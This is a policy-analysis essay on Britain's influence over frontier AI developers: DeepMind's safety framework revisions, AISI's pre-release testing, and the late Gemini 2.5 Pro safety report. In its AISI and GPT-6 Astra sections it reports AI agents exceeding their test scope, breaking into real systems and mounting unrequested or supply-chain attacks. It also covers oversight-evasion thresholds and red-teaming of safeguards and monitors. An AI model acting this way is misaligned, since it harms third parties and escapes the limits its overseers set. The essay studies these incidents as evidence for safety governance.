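Google does not identify this governance function. Its section on governance is a single paragraph saying that it has allocated responsibilities and has procedures for escalating problems. A researcher at GovAI, a research institute, complained in a review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, that readers cannot tell from this who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. The reviewer also noticed that the framework now refers to "Google" where earlier versions had "Google DeepMind". This fits the shift of authority towards the parent company, but it is only slight evidence of who makes the decisions.

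Google's reviewers may also consider its competitors. If another company's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, they can conclude that releasing Google's model adds little risk. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every developer follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest.

### Four versions in two years

DeepMind published version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement. It set seven critical levels, according to a critic's post, *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious*. One covered a model that could earn or acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself on rented computers. The critic also reported a numerical safety buffer between tests, at least a sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). In its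 announcement, *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, DeepMind wrote that it regarded the risks as beyond the reach of existing models and aimed to put the whole framework into practice by early 2025.

Version 2.0 followed on 4 February 2025, six days before the Seoul deadline. It added an approach to deceptive alignment, in which a model might behave as if it shared its developers' aims when it did not, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025). Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) also placed the release in the run-up to the Paris summit. DeepMind had already met the main requirement by having a framework, so the date suggests that it wanted something new to show in Paris.

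iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reported that version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's safety framework, dated 22 September 2025, added a critical level for harmful manipulation and widened oversight of models that only the company's staff use. DeepMind also described levels for models that might undermine human control, but called them exploratory and set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk.

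Version 3.1, of 17 April 2026, is stricter in two main ways. Google added two lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers weapons, and the other covers models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation to get round basic oversight. The second level has criteria for accepting the risk, which the exploratory levels in version 3.0 lacked. Google also raised the recommended security for all misuse levels, adding protection against disloyal staff and well-resourced criminals.

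Version 3.1 no longer has a critical level for a model that copies itself onto rented computers. This may be a change of method, because the level for stealthy models covers part of the same danger. Version 3.1 also drops the sixfold buffer and gives no other number in its place, which looks like a real loss. Google may run tests more often if it finds the buffer inadequate, but outsiders can no longer check whether it tested on time. Google's change log lists the additions in version 3.1 but gives only dates and links for the three earlier versions, so a reader has to compare the documents to find what Google removed.

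### How much of the framework is British

In a footnote to version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind cited the UK government's October 2023 list first, ahead of METR, Anthropic and OpenAI, and it described its approach with the government's phrase, "Responsible Capability Scaling". Version 3.1 still cites the list first, in a longer footnote, but no longer uses the phrase.

This is documentary evidence of only limited influence. METR and Anthropic were already using the term "responsible scaling", and a company might well prefer a government's version of it to a competitor's. By May 2024 DeepMind's two closest rivals both had such a policy, which gave it a strong reason to write one regardless of what ministers wanted. The timing is also inconclusive. DeepMind published its policy before the commitments were public, but Google must have known what it was about to sign,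 and on 20 May Google DeepMind (2024) offered suggestions for what the summit should achieve.

A better test is whether Google adopted the parts of the British list that a laboratory would have been unlikely to adopt for its own purposes. Thresholds, tests, safety margins and safeguards are useful to a company that wants to avoid a disaster, and version 3.1 of Google's framework has all of them. Telling the authorities is more useful to a government. The British list recommended doing so whenever a model crossed a threshold, and again before release. Google only "aims" to share information with governments, and only if a model that has reached a critical level poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". The framework therefore doesn't require Google to tell anyone if Google judges that its safeguards work.

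Google's thresholds are also hard to test, because two experts with the same results could easily disagree about whether a model adds expected harm "at severe scale". The British list also recommended outside verification, such as independent audits, while Google promises to involve external parties "where required or appropriate". The word "required" was not in version 1.0 and probably refers to laws that other governments have since passed.

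DeepMind's framework follows the British list where rival companies were already doing what the list asked, and mostly departs from it where the government's requests would have given outsiders power over the company. British policy probably affected the timing and wording of version 1.0, but there is little evidence that without it DeepMind would have had no framework or a substantially weaker one.

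### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which assesses AI companies' risk management, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them and decides what is tolerable, how it treats them, and how it governs the whole process. One or two researchers first scored each criterion from 0 to 100 per cent, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

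| | Overall | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |

The totals are low partly because of the standard used, which the researchers call aspirational. Aviation had decades to develop its methods. It may be fairer to compare each company with other AI companies. A framework that combined the best existing provision on every criterion would score 51 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, where the British list had asked for precision.

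These scores do not support the idea that DeepMind's British ties make it more responsive to British requests than its rivals. DeepMind has the lowest total of the four, and only Cohere and Magic scored lower on governance. Stelling and colleagues marked DeepMind down for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The scores predate version 3.1, whose single paragraph on governance would probably not raise them much. The gap between DeepMind and Meta means little, because other rankings that also count published research and model cards put DeepMind well ahead.

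The scores also rate documents rather than conduct, so a careless company with a detailed framework would outscore a careful one with a vague framework. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third. They also give xAI as an example of how little a framework can mean in practice. xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft, released its Grok 4 model in July 2025, and then left the thresholds out of the final version in August. Grok 4 had exceeded the draft thresholds for cyber-attacks. xAI also released it without a model card, despite having undertaken to share its test results. The campaign group PauseAI argues in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* that Google breached clauses I and VIII when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro.

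### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a test of whether a company keeps its promises once doing so becomes expensive. It was the first policy of its kind and had the highest score of the twelve policies. In the version METR examined in December 2025, Anthropic had set conditions for halting both the release and development of a model if its safeguards were inadequate.

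Anthropic replaced that version with version 3.0 in February 2026, according to METR's *Published company policies*. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped its pledge to pause when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. However, the new policy also introduced regular risk reports, and Anthropic has undertaken to seek outside review of them under certain conditions.

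The change is hard to reconcile with clause IV of the Seoul commitments, which makes no exception for a company with a rival close behind. Whether it breaches the clause is debatable, because the signatories kept the right to revise their approach if they gave public reasons. Either way, the commitments did not prevent it. Anthropic had made its pledge before Seoul, so at most Britain might have made an existing promise harder to abandon. Any such effect was too weak to stop Anthropic when competition gave it a reason to abandon the pledge.

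This example covers only one clause from one company, and the other signatories may be less willing to change. But Google could reach a similar result without rewriting its framework, because its reviewers can already consider the safeguards on competitors' models when they decide how much risk is acceptable.

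## Testing by the AI Security Institute and what developers changed

A safety framework commits a developer to tests that it designs, runs and judges itself. Government officials who also test a model before its release may find faults that the developer missed. The developer can then fix the faults, delay the release or release the model anyway. British ministers were announcing this kind of access by June 2023, several months before AISI existed.

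### Sunak's announcement and the Bletchley text

In his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), Sunak said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had "committed to give early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". The access would help the government build better tests and understand what the systems could do.

The terms "early" and "priority" are vague. Early access could begin months before a release or the night before, and priority access might only mean more generous use of a model already on sale. A week after the speech, it was still unclear what the three companies had pledged to share, according to The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023).

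The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from a session on 2 November at the Bletchley Park summit, contains weaker commitments than Sunak's sentence. It records that ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including all four with London offices, "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models. They agreed that the risks of new models need rigorous assessment before and after release. But no company undertakes in the statement to give a model to a government.

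The statement also gives governments a role in seeing that outsiders evaluate models "developed within their countries", which for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta means the United States. Britain could still claim an interest because people there would use the models, and the statement preserves the right of governments in that position to protect their citizens.

Ministers described the outcome in stronger terms. Sunak said that governments and companies would "work together on testing the safety of new AI models before they are released". The UK government said in a press release that the agreement moved away from leaving companies solely responsible for deciding whether their models were safe. UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) reported that it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding.

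### Who had given access by spring 2024

In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the companies had not let AISI test their models before release. According to a summary of the story in the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, only Google DeepMind had shared models with AISI beforehand, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Politico cited four people close to the matter for its reporting on OpenAI and Meta, which were both about to release new models.

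Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", and said Anthropic was discussing with AISI how such testing might work. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, objected to companies "jumping through hoops in each and every single different jurisdiction". He said Meta's main relationship was with AISI's American counterpart.

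Critics accused the companies of breaking a promise, while others doubted that the companies had made one. The documents support the doubters. The Bletchley text contains no promise of access, and the public learned of the June 2023 promise from Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, who stood to gain from announcing it. Meta was not one of the three companies he named.

On the other hand, Sunak had twice described an agreement on testing in public, and a company that thought he was wrong could have corrected him. Clark and Clegg complained that testing was impractical, which is different from denying that anyone had agreed to it. The companies probably agreed to something in conversation, without details. That makes their behaviour in early 2024 disappointing, but it doesn't show that any of them broke a specific promise.

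Weeks later, on 20 May, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published its *Fourth progress report* (2024). In it, AISI's chair wrote that the institute had tested a frontier model before deployment and that leading companies had shown "real engagement" with such testing. He did not name the model or its developer. His mention of a single model is consistent with Politico's report that only DeepMind had given access. The detailed results AISI published that day came from models that anyone could already use.

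By the end of 2024 the position had changed. *Updates on AISI's work*, the AI Security Institute's list of publications, includes reports on pre-deployment tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December. AISI ran both tests jointly with its American counterpart.

The joint tests make it hard to credit Britain alone. AISI had become a more useful partner, with more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, but the British and American institutes had agreed that April to test models together and share access to them. If other companies shared Meta's view that their main relationship was with Washington, AISI may have gained some of its access through the American institute.

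### How a test works

A test begins with an agreement between AISI and the developer. Because access is voluntary, the developer ultimately decides which version of a model AISI sees, when, and with which safeguards switched off. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI's researchers do not receive information about how companies train the leading models. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, explains in *Safety first?* that without knowing what is in the training data, testers find it very hard to judge whether a model has dangerous abilities that nobody thought to look for. Many evaluators also told the Ada Lovelace Institute that current methods serve companies better than they serve regulators or the public.

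AISI then tests what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. When measuring capabilities, testers may have the developer's filters turned off, because a filter that blocks an answer also hides whether the model could have given it. To test the safeguards, a red team (specialists who play the attacker) tries to get prohibited help from a model with its protections in place. By May 2024 AISI was testing for cyber-attacks, chemical and biological risks, weaknesses in safeguards, and the ability to act autonomously. It has since added tests of whether models work against their users' intentions.

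AISI's cyber tests include 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Many are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many steps. Testers run each exercise several times with a fixed limit on computing and record how often the model succeeds or how far it gets.

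Testing times vary. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that AISI's red team needed about six hours to bypass the safeguards of a new version of ChatGPT and get hacking advice. A full assessment involves many such exercises, and a short period of access limits what testers can attempt. More computing power also raises a model's scores, so a test with too little time or computing power can understate the danger.

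The developer sees the results, and AISI shares some of them with British security agencies. AISI publishes headline findings on some models but keeps much of its research private. It has good reason to do so, since a detailed account of a weakness would help attackers until the developer fixed it. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the developer has fixed it.

When the government founded AISI, it wrote that the tests would not designate any system as "safe" and that the institute would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions", in a passage the law firm Pinsent Masons quoted at the time. Sunak told The New York Times in 2026 that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". Under the arrangements his government made, AISI can report the problems it finds, but only the company can decide whether they are serious enough to delay a product.

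The tests also carry risk. On 28 July 2026, the security team at the AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a cyber test. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. OpenAI wrote that AISI had given the agents live internet access and turned off the model's cyber classifiers, filters that detect dangerous requests. The instructions listed several systems as out of bounds but did not explain how the agents could use the open internet, which AISI identified as a possible cause.

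OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the unauthorised actions. AISI later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had also pursued an attack that nobody had requested. In October, AISI described security changes to its testing environment. Developers now have a legitimate reason to hesitate before giving AISI a powerful model with its filters off.

### Repairs and stronger safeguards

Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, gives the clearest testimony that AISI's tests lead to changes. His team shares the problems it finds with the companies. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," he told The New York Times, adding that the companies strengthen their systems together with AISI.

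Davies sees the exchanges with developers directly, so his account is evidence that the institute influences them. But he works for the institute whose usefulness is in question, and he doesn't identify a specific fault, the company that fixed it or the date. He spoke of stronger systems but did not claim that a company had changed a release date.

The AI Security Institute's work with American developers gives his account some support. In September 2025 the institute published a post on its work with Anthropic and OpenAI to improve the security of their models. In July 2026 it reported early lessons from attacking frontier companies' internal monitors, the systems that watch for misbehaviour by models the companies use themselves. A company has little reason to let outsiders attack its internal defences repeatedly if it plans to ignore the findings.

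In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI describes fixing weaknesses found by internal and external red-teaming, then re-testing new models to check that those weaknesses have not returned. A report from AISI could enter this process like any other. But OpenAI does not credit AISI with any particular fix there, and it has its own reasons to fix weaknesses that criminals could use.

AISI found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, including Claude and Gemini, The New York Times reported. The developers had either missed these gaps in their own checks or left them open. Without AISI, the developers' own red teams or the outside ones they hire might have found the same gaps, and someone else, perhaps an attacker, might have found many of them later. So the most plausible effect of AISI's red team is that companies repair some weaknesses sooner than they otherwise would, which can be valuable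 even if it doesn't change what they build or when they release it.

The same finding suggests that companies have not been able to turn each round of reports into a lasting solution. If they had, AISI should by now be testing some models without finding major gaps. But AISI may be improving its attacks as fast as the companies improve their defences, in which case a constant failure rate would hide real progress.

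### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and did not release it to the public, because it feared that the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive access for safety testing. It published its findings six days after the announcement.

Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). AISI also tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from initial exploration to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three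 of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon afterwards, and then a newer version of Mythos Preview. Shah (2026) described the newer version in mid-May in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on industrial control systems.

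| Model | Expert-level tasks | "The Last Ones" completed | "Cooling Tower" completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 73% | 3 of 10 attempts | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 2 of 10 attempts | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | Not reported | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 in the first column is not reliable. Digital Watch reported that when AISI compared the two models directly, Mythos Preview scored 68.6 per cent, slightly below GPT-5.5. AISI may have changed the tasks between the two reports.

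The simulated networks were also easier targets than many real ones because they had no staff defending them and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

Keeping the model from the public was a large concession for a company that sells access to models. It would count as a constraint if AISI had caused it, but the public evidence suggests that Anthropic acted on its own assessment. Anthropic announced the restriction before AISI published anything. AISI may have shared results privately before 7 April, but its report mentions no change that Anthropic made in response to the tests.

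In its published advice, AISI told organisations other than the developer to install security updates, control who can use their systems and keep proper logs. Security experts cited the test results widely, and British companies may have improved their defences because of them. Policy can reduce the danger from a model in this way even if the developer changes nothing.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a clearer case of delay, because OpenAI admitted to one. On 7 August 2026 the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyber-attacks, the highest in its safety framework. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes this conclusion to the company's recent evaluations and to "expert assessments". On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the level.

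OpenAI explained in *Path to Astra* that between these dates it delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It had already paused some training for two weeks after OpenAI agents running a cyber evaluation in July broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It held back a large training run until 28 August.

OpenAI also changed the product. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of disguised or manipulative requests for prohibited hacking help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company at first limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company also began to monitor Astra for misbehaviour whenever customers let the model use outside tools, which requires significant computing power.

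British policy was meant to constrain and shape developers' behaviour in these ways. But OpenAI cited its own tests, its own framework and a serious accident as its reasons. It did not name the experts it consulted in August, who could have included experts from AISI. The accident alone would have given any developer a strong motive to slow down.

The AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations, Astra engaged in unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people rely on.

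OpenAI had reached almost the opposite conclusion. It had given the models very hard hacking tasks, along with a chance to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol took that chance in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one that best respected its instructions and limits.

Both results could be correct, because the tests put the models in different situations. OpenAI had also built its test around the Hugging Face incident, so success there may not carry over to other kinds of attack. Independent testing was useful here because a customer who read only OpenAI's account would have concluded that unauthorised attacks were a problem with the older model.

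The finding had no visible effect on the release. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and AISI published its result on 28 September. If OpenAI had the result before the launch, it went ahead anyway, perhaps because it trusted the new monitoring to catch such behaviour. It may even have strengthened the monitoring in response, although it described the system as a copy of one it already used internally. It is also possible that OpenAI received the result only after the launch.

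The documents changed slightly after the launch. On 9 September OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting. AISI's result illustrates that warning well, but it came nearly three weeks later. OpenAI does not attribute any revision to AISI in the card's change log, which runs to 29 September.

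### DeepMind's agreements of December 2025

Google DeepMind made two agreements with British bodies in December 2025, both announced on the 11th. The broader one is with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which includes AISI. This agreement, the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), lasts 36 months from the last signature, so it should run until about the end of 2028.

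Most of the memorandum concerns the use of AI rather than its safety. DeepMind and Google's cloud business will explore a version of Gemini for government departments, and DeepMind will try to develop one based on England's national curriculum. British scientists get priority access to DeepMind's research tools. In the third part, on security, DeepMind promises to exchange more technical information with AISI, including signs that AI progress is accelerating, and to give the institute "priority technical access to its frontier models".

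That wording closely matches the "early or priority access" that Sunak announced in June 2023, but DeepMind's promise is now in writing and covers a set period. The memorandum does not define "priority" or guarantee access before release, a minimum time for testing, or access with the safeguards switched off. DeepMind could therefore show AISI a model on the morning of its launch and argue that it had complied.

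The government could do little if DeepMind gave no access. The memorandum is "voluntary, not legally binding", and creates no financial commitments. Ministers could complain or withdraw from the partnership, but they could not sue for breach of contract. Google may still hesitate to embarrass a government that could buy its products, even though the memorandum states that taking part will neither help nor harm its bids for contracts.

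Demis Hassabis signed the memorandum as chief executive of Google DeepMind, but the legal party is Google LLC of Mountain View, California, which is referred to in the memorandum as "Google DeepMind". Hassabis has since given up that post, and the person in charge of Gemini works in California. Because no court will enforce the agreement, it depends on the people who feel bound by it, so this change may matter more than the formal term of 36 months.

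The other agreement is a research partnership with AISI itself. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, announced it for DeepMind, with no end date. The two organisations will share models, data and ideas, and publish some of their work together. They plan to study three subjects:

- *Monitoring AI reasoning.* Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Researchers want to know how far people can rely on reading these steps to see what a model is doing.
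- *Social and emotional effects.* A model may follow its instructions correctly and still behave in ways that harm the user's wellbeing.
- *Economic effects.* Researchers will simulate real work tasks and have experts score them, to help predict how AI will affect employment.

The research is useful, and the first subject could eventually improve how all developers supervise their models. But the research gives AISI no say over a particular release. DeepMind also presented it as an extension of its existing cooperation, so it is weak evidence that AISI changed the laboratory's direction.

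OpenAI had signed a memorandum with the government five months earlier. OpenAI (2025) described the memorandum's focus as the economic and societal benefits of AI, which resembles most of DeepMind's agreement. A company therefore does not need a London headquarters to sign such a document.

### DeepMind's record beside OpenAI's and Anthropic's

The April 2024 reports are the best evidence that being in London made DeepMind more cooperative. All four companies had attended the same session at Bletchley and heard much the same request from ministers, but only DeepMind was reported to have given AISI a model before release. Isaac and Larter support this account by dating DeepMind's partnership on testing its most capable models to AISI's foundation in November 2023. Four companies are a small sample, and DeepMind may have moved first for another reason, such as having a model ready at the right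 time. But Hassabis's links to the government and the short distance between the two organisations probably helped.

This evidence is about access, and there is less public information on what DeepMind did with the results than on what its American rivals did. Isaac and Larter write that testing is a critical part of DeepMind's safety strategy, but mention no weakness that AISI found and DeepMind repaired. AISI's list of publications up to late October 2026 contains posts devoted to particular models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Astra, but no post with a Gemini model in its title. AISI may discuss Gemini in broader reports, or DeepMind may prefer to receive results in confidence. Davies did not say that DeepMind was among the companies that fix what his team finds, though it could well be, especially as AISI found gaps in Gemini.

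Anthropic and OpenAI gave AISI access later and have since let more of it be made public. Anthropic gave AISI an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025 so AISI could study whether the model acted against its users' intentions. AISI has tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers off, and later published a result on Astra that contradicted OpenAI's own message. There is reasonable evidence that AISI influenced these two companies through repairs and joint work on safeguards, though much of it comes from AISI. The evidence that AISI delayed a release is poor for all three companies. OpenAI's delay of Astra is well documented but has other explanations, and Anthropic announced its restriction on Mythos Preview before AISI's results were public.

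DeepMind's early lead in cooperation also did not last. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, reported that by September 2025 the way DeepMind released new models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, had led campaigners to fear it was failing to keep its promises on testing, while OpenAI and Anthropic were working more closely with the testing institutes.

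## The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro and its late safety report

The campaigners' fears about DeepMind came from the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. Google claimed that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but published no model card with it. Google had signed the Seoul commitments ten months earlier, so the release was an early test of whether those commitments would influence a developer that was in a hurry to release a model.

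### Five months of questions

Fortune, an American business magazine, asked Google about the missing card. On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company had run internal tests before the release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported that no card had appeared and that the spokesperson had not addressed Fortune's question about whether the British or American government institute had evaluated the model.

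According to TIME, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch on 3 April that the model card was delayed because the release was "experimental". She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a card when it launched the finished product.

Google published the first version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Only about two of its seven numbered pages concern safety. Google listed tests for dangerous capabilities but gave no results, and said that a report on them was "coming soon". The card mentions no testers from outside Google. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager". Kahn and Nolan reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025) that Google called any suggestion that it had broken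 its commitments "inaccurate".

On 28 April, more than a month after the public began using the model, Google replaced the card with a 17-page version that included results for the first time. It revised the card again on 9 May. The May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reported that the model had not reached any of the critical capability levels in the company's Frontier Safety Framework. But the model had reached the alert threshold for help with cyber-attacks, so Google planned to test models more often and speed up its work on safeguards.

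A longer technical report followed in late June. According to PauseAI, none of the documents Google published between April and June named the outside testers or revealed whether any government had taken part.

On 29 August, PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025). Sixty parliamentarians had signed it, including the former defence secretary Des Browne. The list has since grown to 63 and includes members of the Westminster, Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The signatories accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" and asked it to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, set a timeline for future safety reports, and name the government agencies and outside testers for each model, with the dates of their tests.

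TIME and Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (2025) both placed the Seoul summit in February 2024, but it took place in May.

Google DeepMind told TIME that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. Answering a question Fortune had asked in April, it also said that AISI had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the release on 25 March. The company named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as other outside testers.

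### Was the report too late?

The signatories of the Seoul text, available from AGORA, promised to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations" and suitable uses. They also promised to be transparent with the public about how they carried out the commitments. The parliamentarians argued that Google broke its promises by releasing the model without a safety report. Google maintained that it had kept its commitments and that it would publish the full report later, once per family of models.

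Google has the better argument on the wording, because the signatories set no deadline for reporting on a new model. PauseAI accepts something close to this in its background document, where it accuses Google of violating only the "spirit" of clause I by publishing late. The late report was still a poor way to keep the promise, because people use a safety report to decide whether and how to rely on a model, and many had already decided before this one appeared.

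The United States, not Britain, had arranged the commitment that most directly covered the missing report. At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art, and to include its tests for dangerous capabilities. Nolan and Kahn thought that Gemini 2.5 Pro almost certainly qualified.

A more serious question is whether Google had finished testing the model when it released it. Under clause I, signatories assess the risks of a model "before deploying" it. Bankston suspected that the safety tests were still incomplete in mid-April. The spokesperson's statement of 2 April gives his suspicion some support. In it, the spokesperson mentioned development tests and "assurance evaluations", which check a model against Google's content policies, but did not mention the tests for dangerous capabilities.

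The two versions of the card also differ. In April Google wrote that it had run a range of evaluations "prior to release", and it listed the dangerous-capability tests among them. By May it had removed the words "prior to release" and moved those tests to a separate section, which explained that evaluations of Gemini 2.0, the previous generation, had given Google confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. These changes may be ordinary editing, but they would also be consistent with Google having decided to release the new model based on tests of the old one, and to run some of the new tests afterwards.

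Google's framework allowed for this kind of reasoning, because its alert thresholds are meant to leave a margin until the next round of tests. The margin was enough, since Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an alert threshold but stayed below the critical level. On a generous reading, an inference from the previous model counts as a risk assessment, so Google complied with clause I. But few readers of "before deploying that model or system" would expect the assessment to depend on a different model.

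### What Google disclosed about outside tests

Clause VIII commits signatories to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing risks. Google did not disclose whether governments were involved, even when reporters asked, and PauseAI regards this as an explicit breach.

Google's first card does not meet the clause, because it contains nothing about outside testers. The fuller May version is somewhat better. In it, Google said that outsiders had tested for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but that it would "report solely on internal evaluations". It added that the outsiders' work covered chemistry, where Google had not run its own open-ended tests with expert assessment. Google therefore withheld the outside findings on chemistry, where its own testing was least thorough.

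A company could defend this by pointing out that the signatories promised to explain *how* outsiders take part, not to name them or publish their findings, and that detailed findings on weapons could help an attacker. That defence covers the missing names and results, but not the failure to say whether governments took part, and governments are the clause's first example. Google could have said in one sentence whether AISI had the model without revealing anything useful to an attacker or a competitor.

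Google might also argue that clause VIII covers its testing process in general and doesn't require details for each model. The wording permits this reading, but even a general description would have to include the role of governments, and according to PauseAI, the reports on Gemini 2.5 did not. This charge has the best support in the text of any in the letter. Google probably did breach the clause, and it partly repaired the breach in August by answering TIME.

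### The "experimental" defence

Doshi's explanation is partly reasonable. A developer that shows an unfinished model to a limited group can find faults before the full launch, and a card for an early version may soon be out of date. If Google had given the model to only a few thousand volunteers, the missing card would have mattered much less.

But TIME reported that Google had opened the model to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people, days before Doshi spoke, because it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap". The parliamentarians replied that a model anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense".

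Google's own documents also weaken the defence. The first card is for a model called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview", but its benchmark scores come from the experimental model of 25 March. In a footnote to the May version, Google said it now called the model in the first card "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)". Google had therefore changed the model's label between March and April, not turned an experiment into a finished product. It could have published at least the benchmark scores and the description three weeks earlier.

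Google DeepMind says in a footnote to *Model cards*, its list of model cards, that it released Gemini 2.0 Pro "as an experimental model only". Under Doshi's rule, a model that kept that label would never need a card, however many people used it.

The Seoul signatories made no exception for experimental models. They defined frontier AI by its capabilities, and Google was advertising Gemini 2.5 Pro as the most capable model available. But they did not define "deploy", which left Google some room to argue that an experimental release did not count. The parliamentarians' first demand would have removed that ambiguity.

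### AISI's access after the release

Google DeepMind told TIME that as part of its development process "our models undergo rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Most readers would take this to mean that AISI tested the model before the public could use it. The statement is defensible only because Google kept developing the model after 25 March, so AISI may have tested it before the May version or the final one.

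Google had no written duty to give AISI the model sooner. Neither Sunak's 2023 announcement nor the Bletchley text had created one. Under Clause I, companies should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", by evaluators such as independent testers, the company's home government (for Google, the US government) and other bodies that government approves. AISI could count as an independent tester, but Google decides whether AISI's involvement is appropriate.

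Late access was still a step backwards. Google had given AISI earlier generations of Gemini, according to Nolan and Kahn, and in April 2024 DeepMind was reportedly the only one of the four companies to have shared a model before release. A year later it released its most capable model without sharing it first. Tests after a release can lead to repairs, but they come too late to inform the decision to release. If DeepMind's ties to London had made it more cooperative in 2024, they were not enough to keep it sharing models before release once Google had a leading model it wanted to distribute quickly.

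### What ministers did

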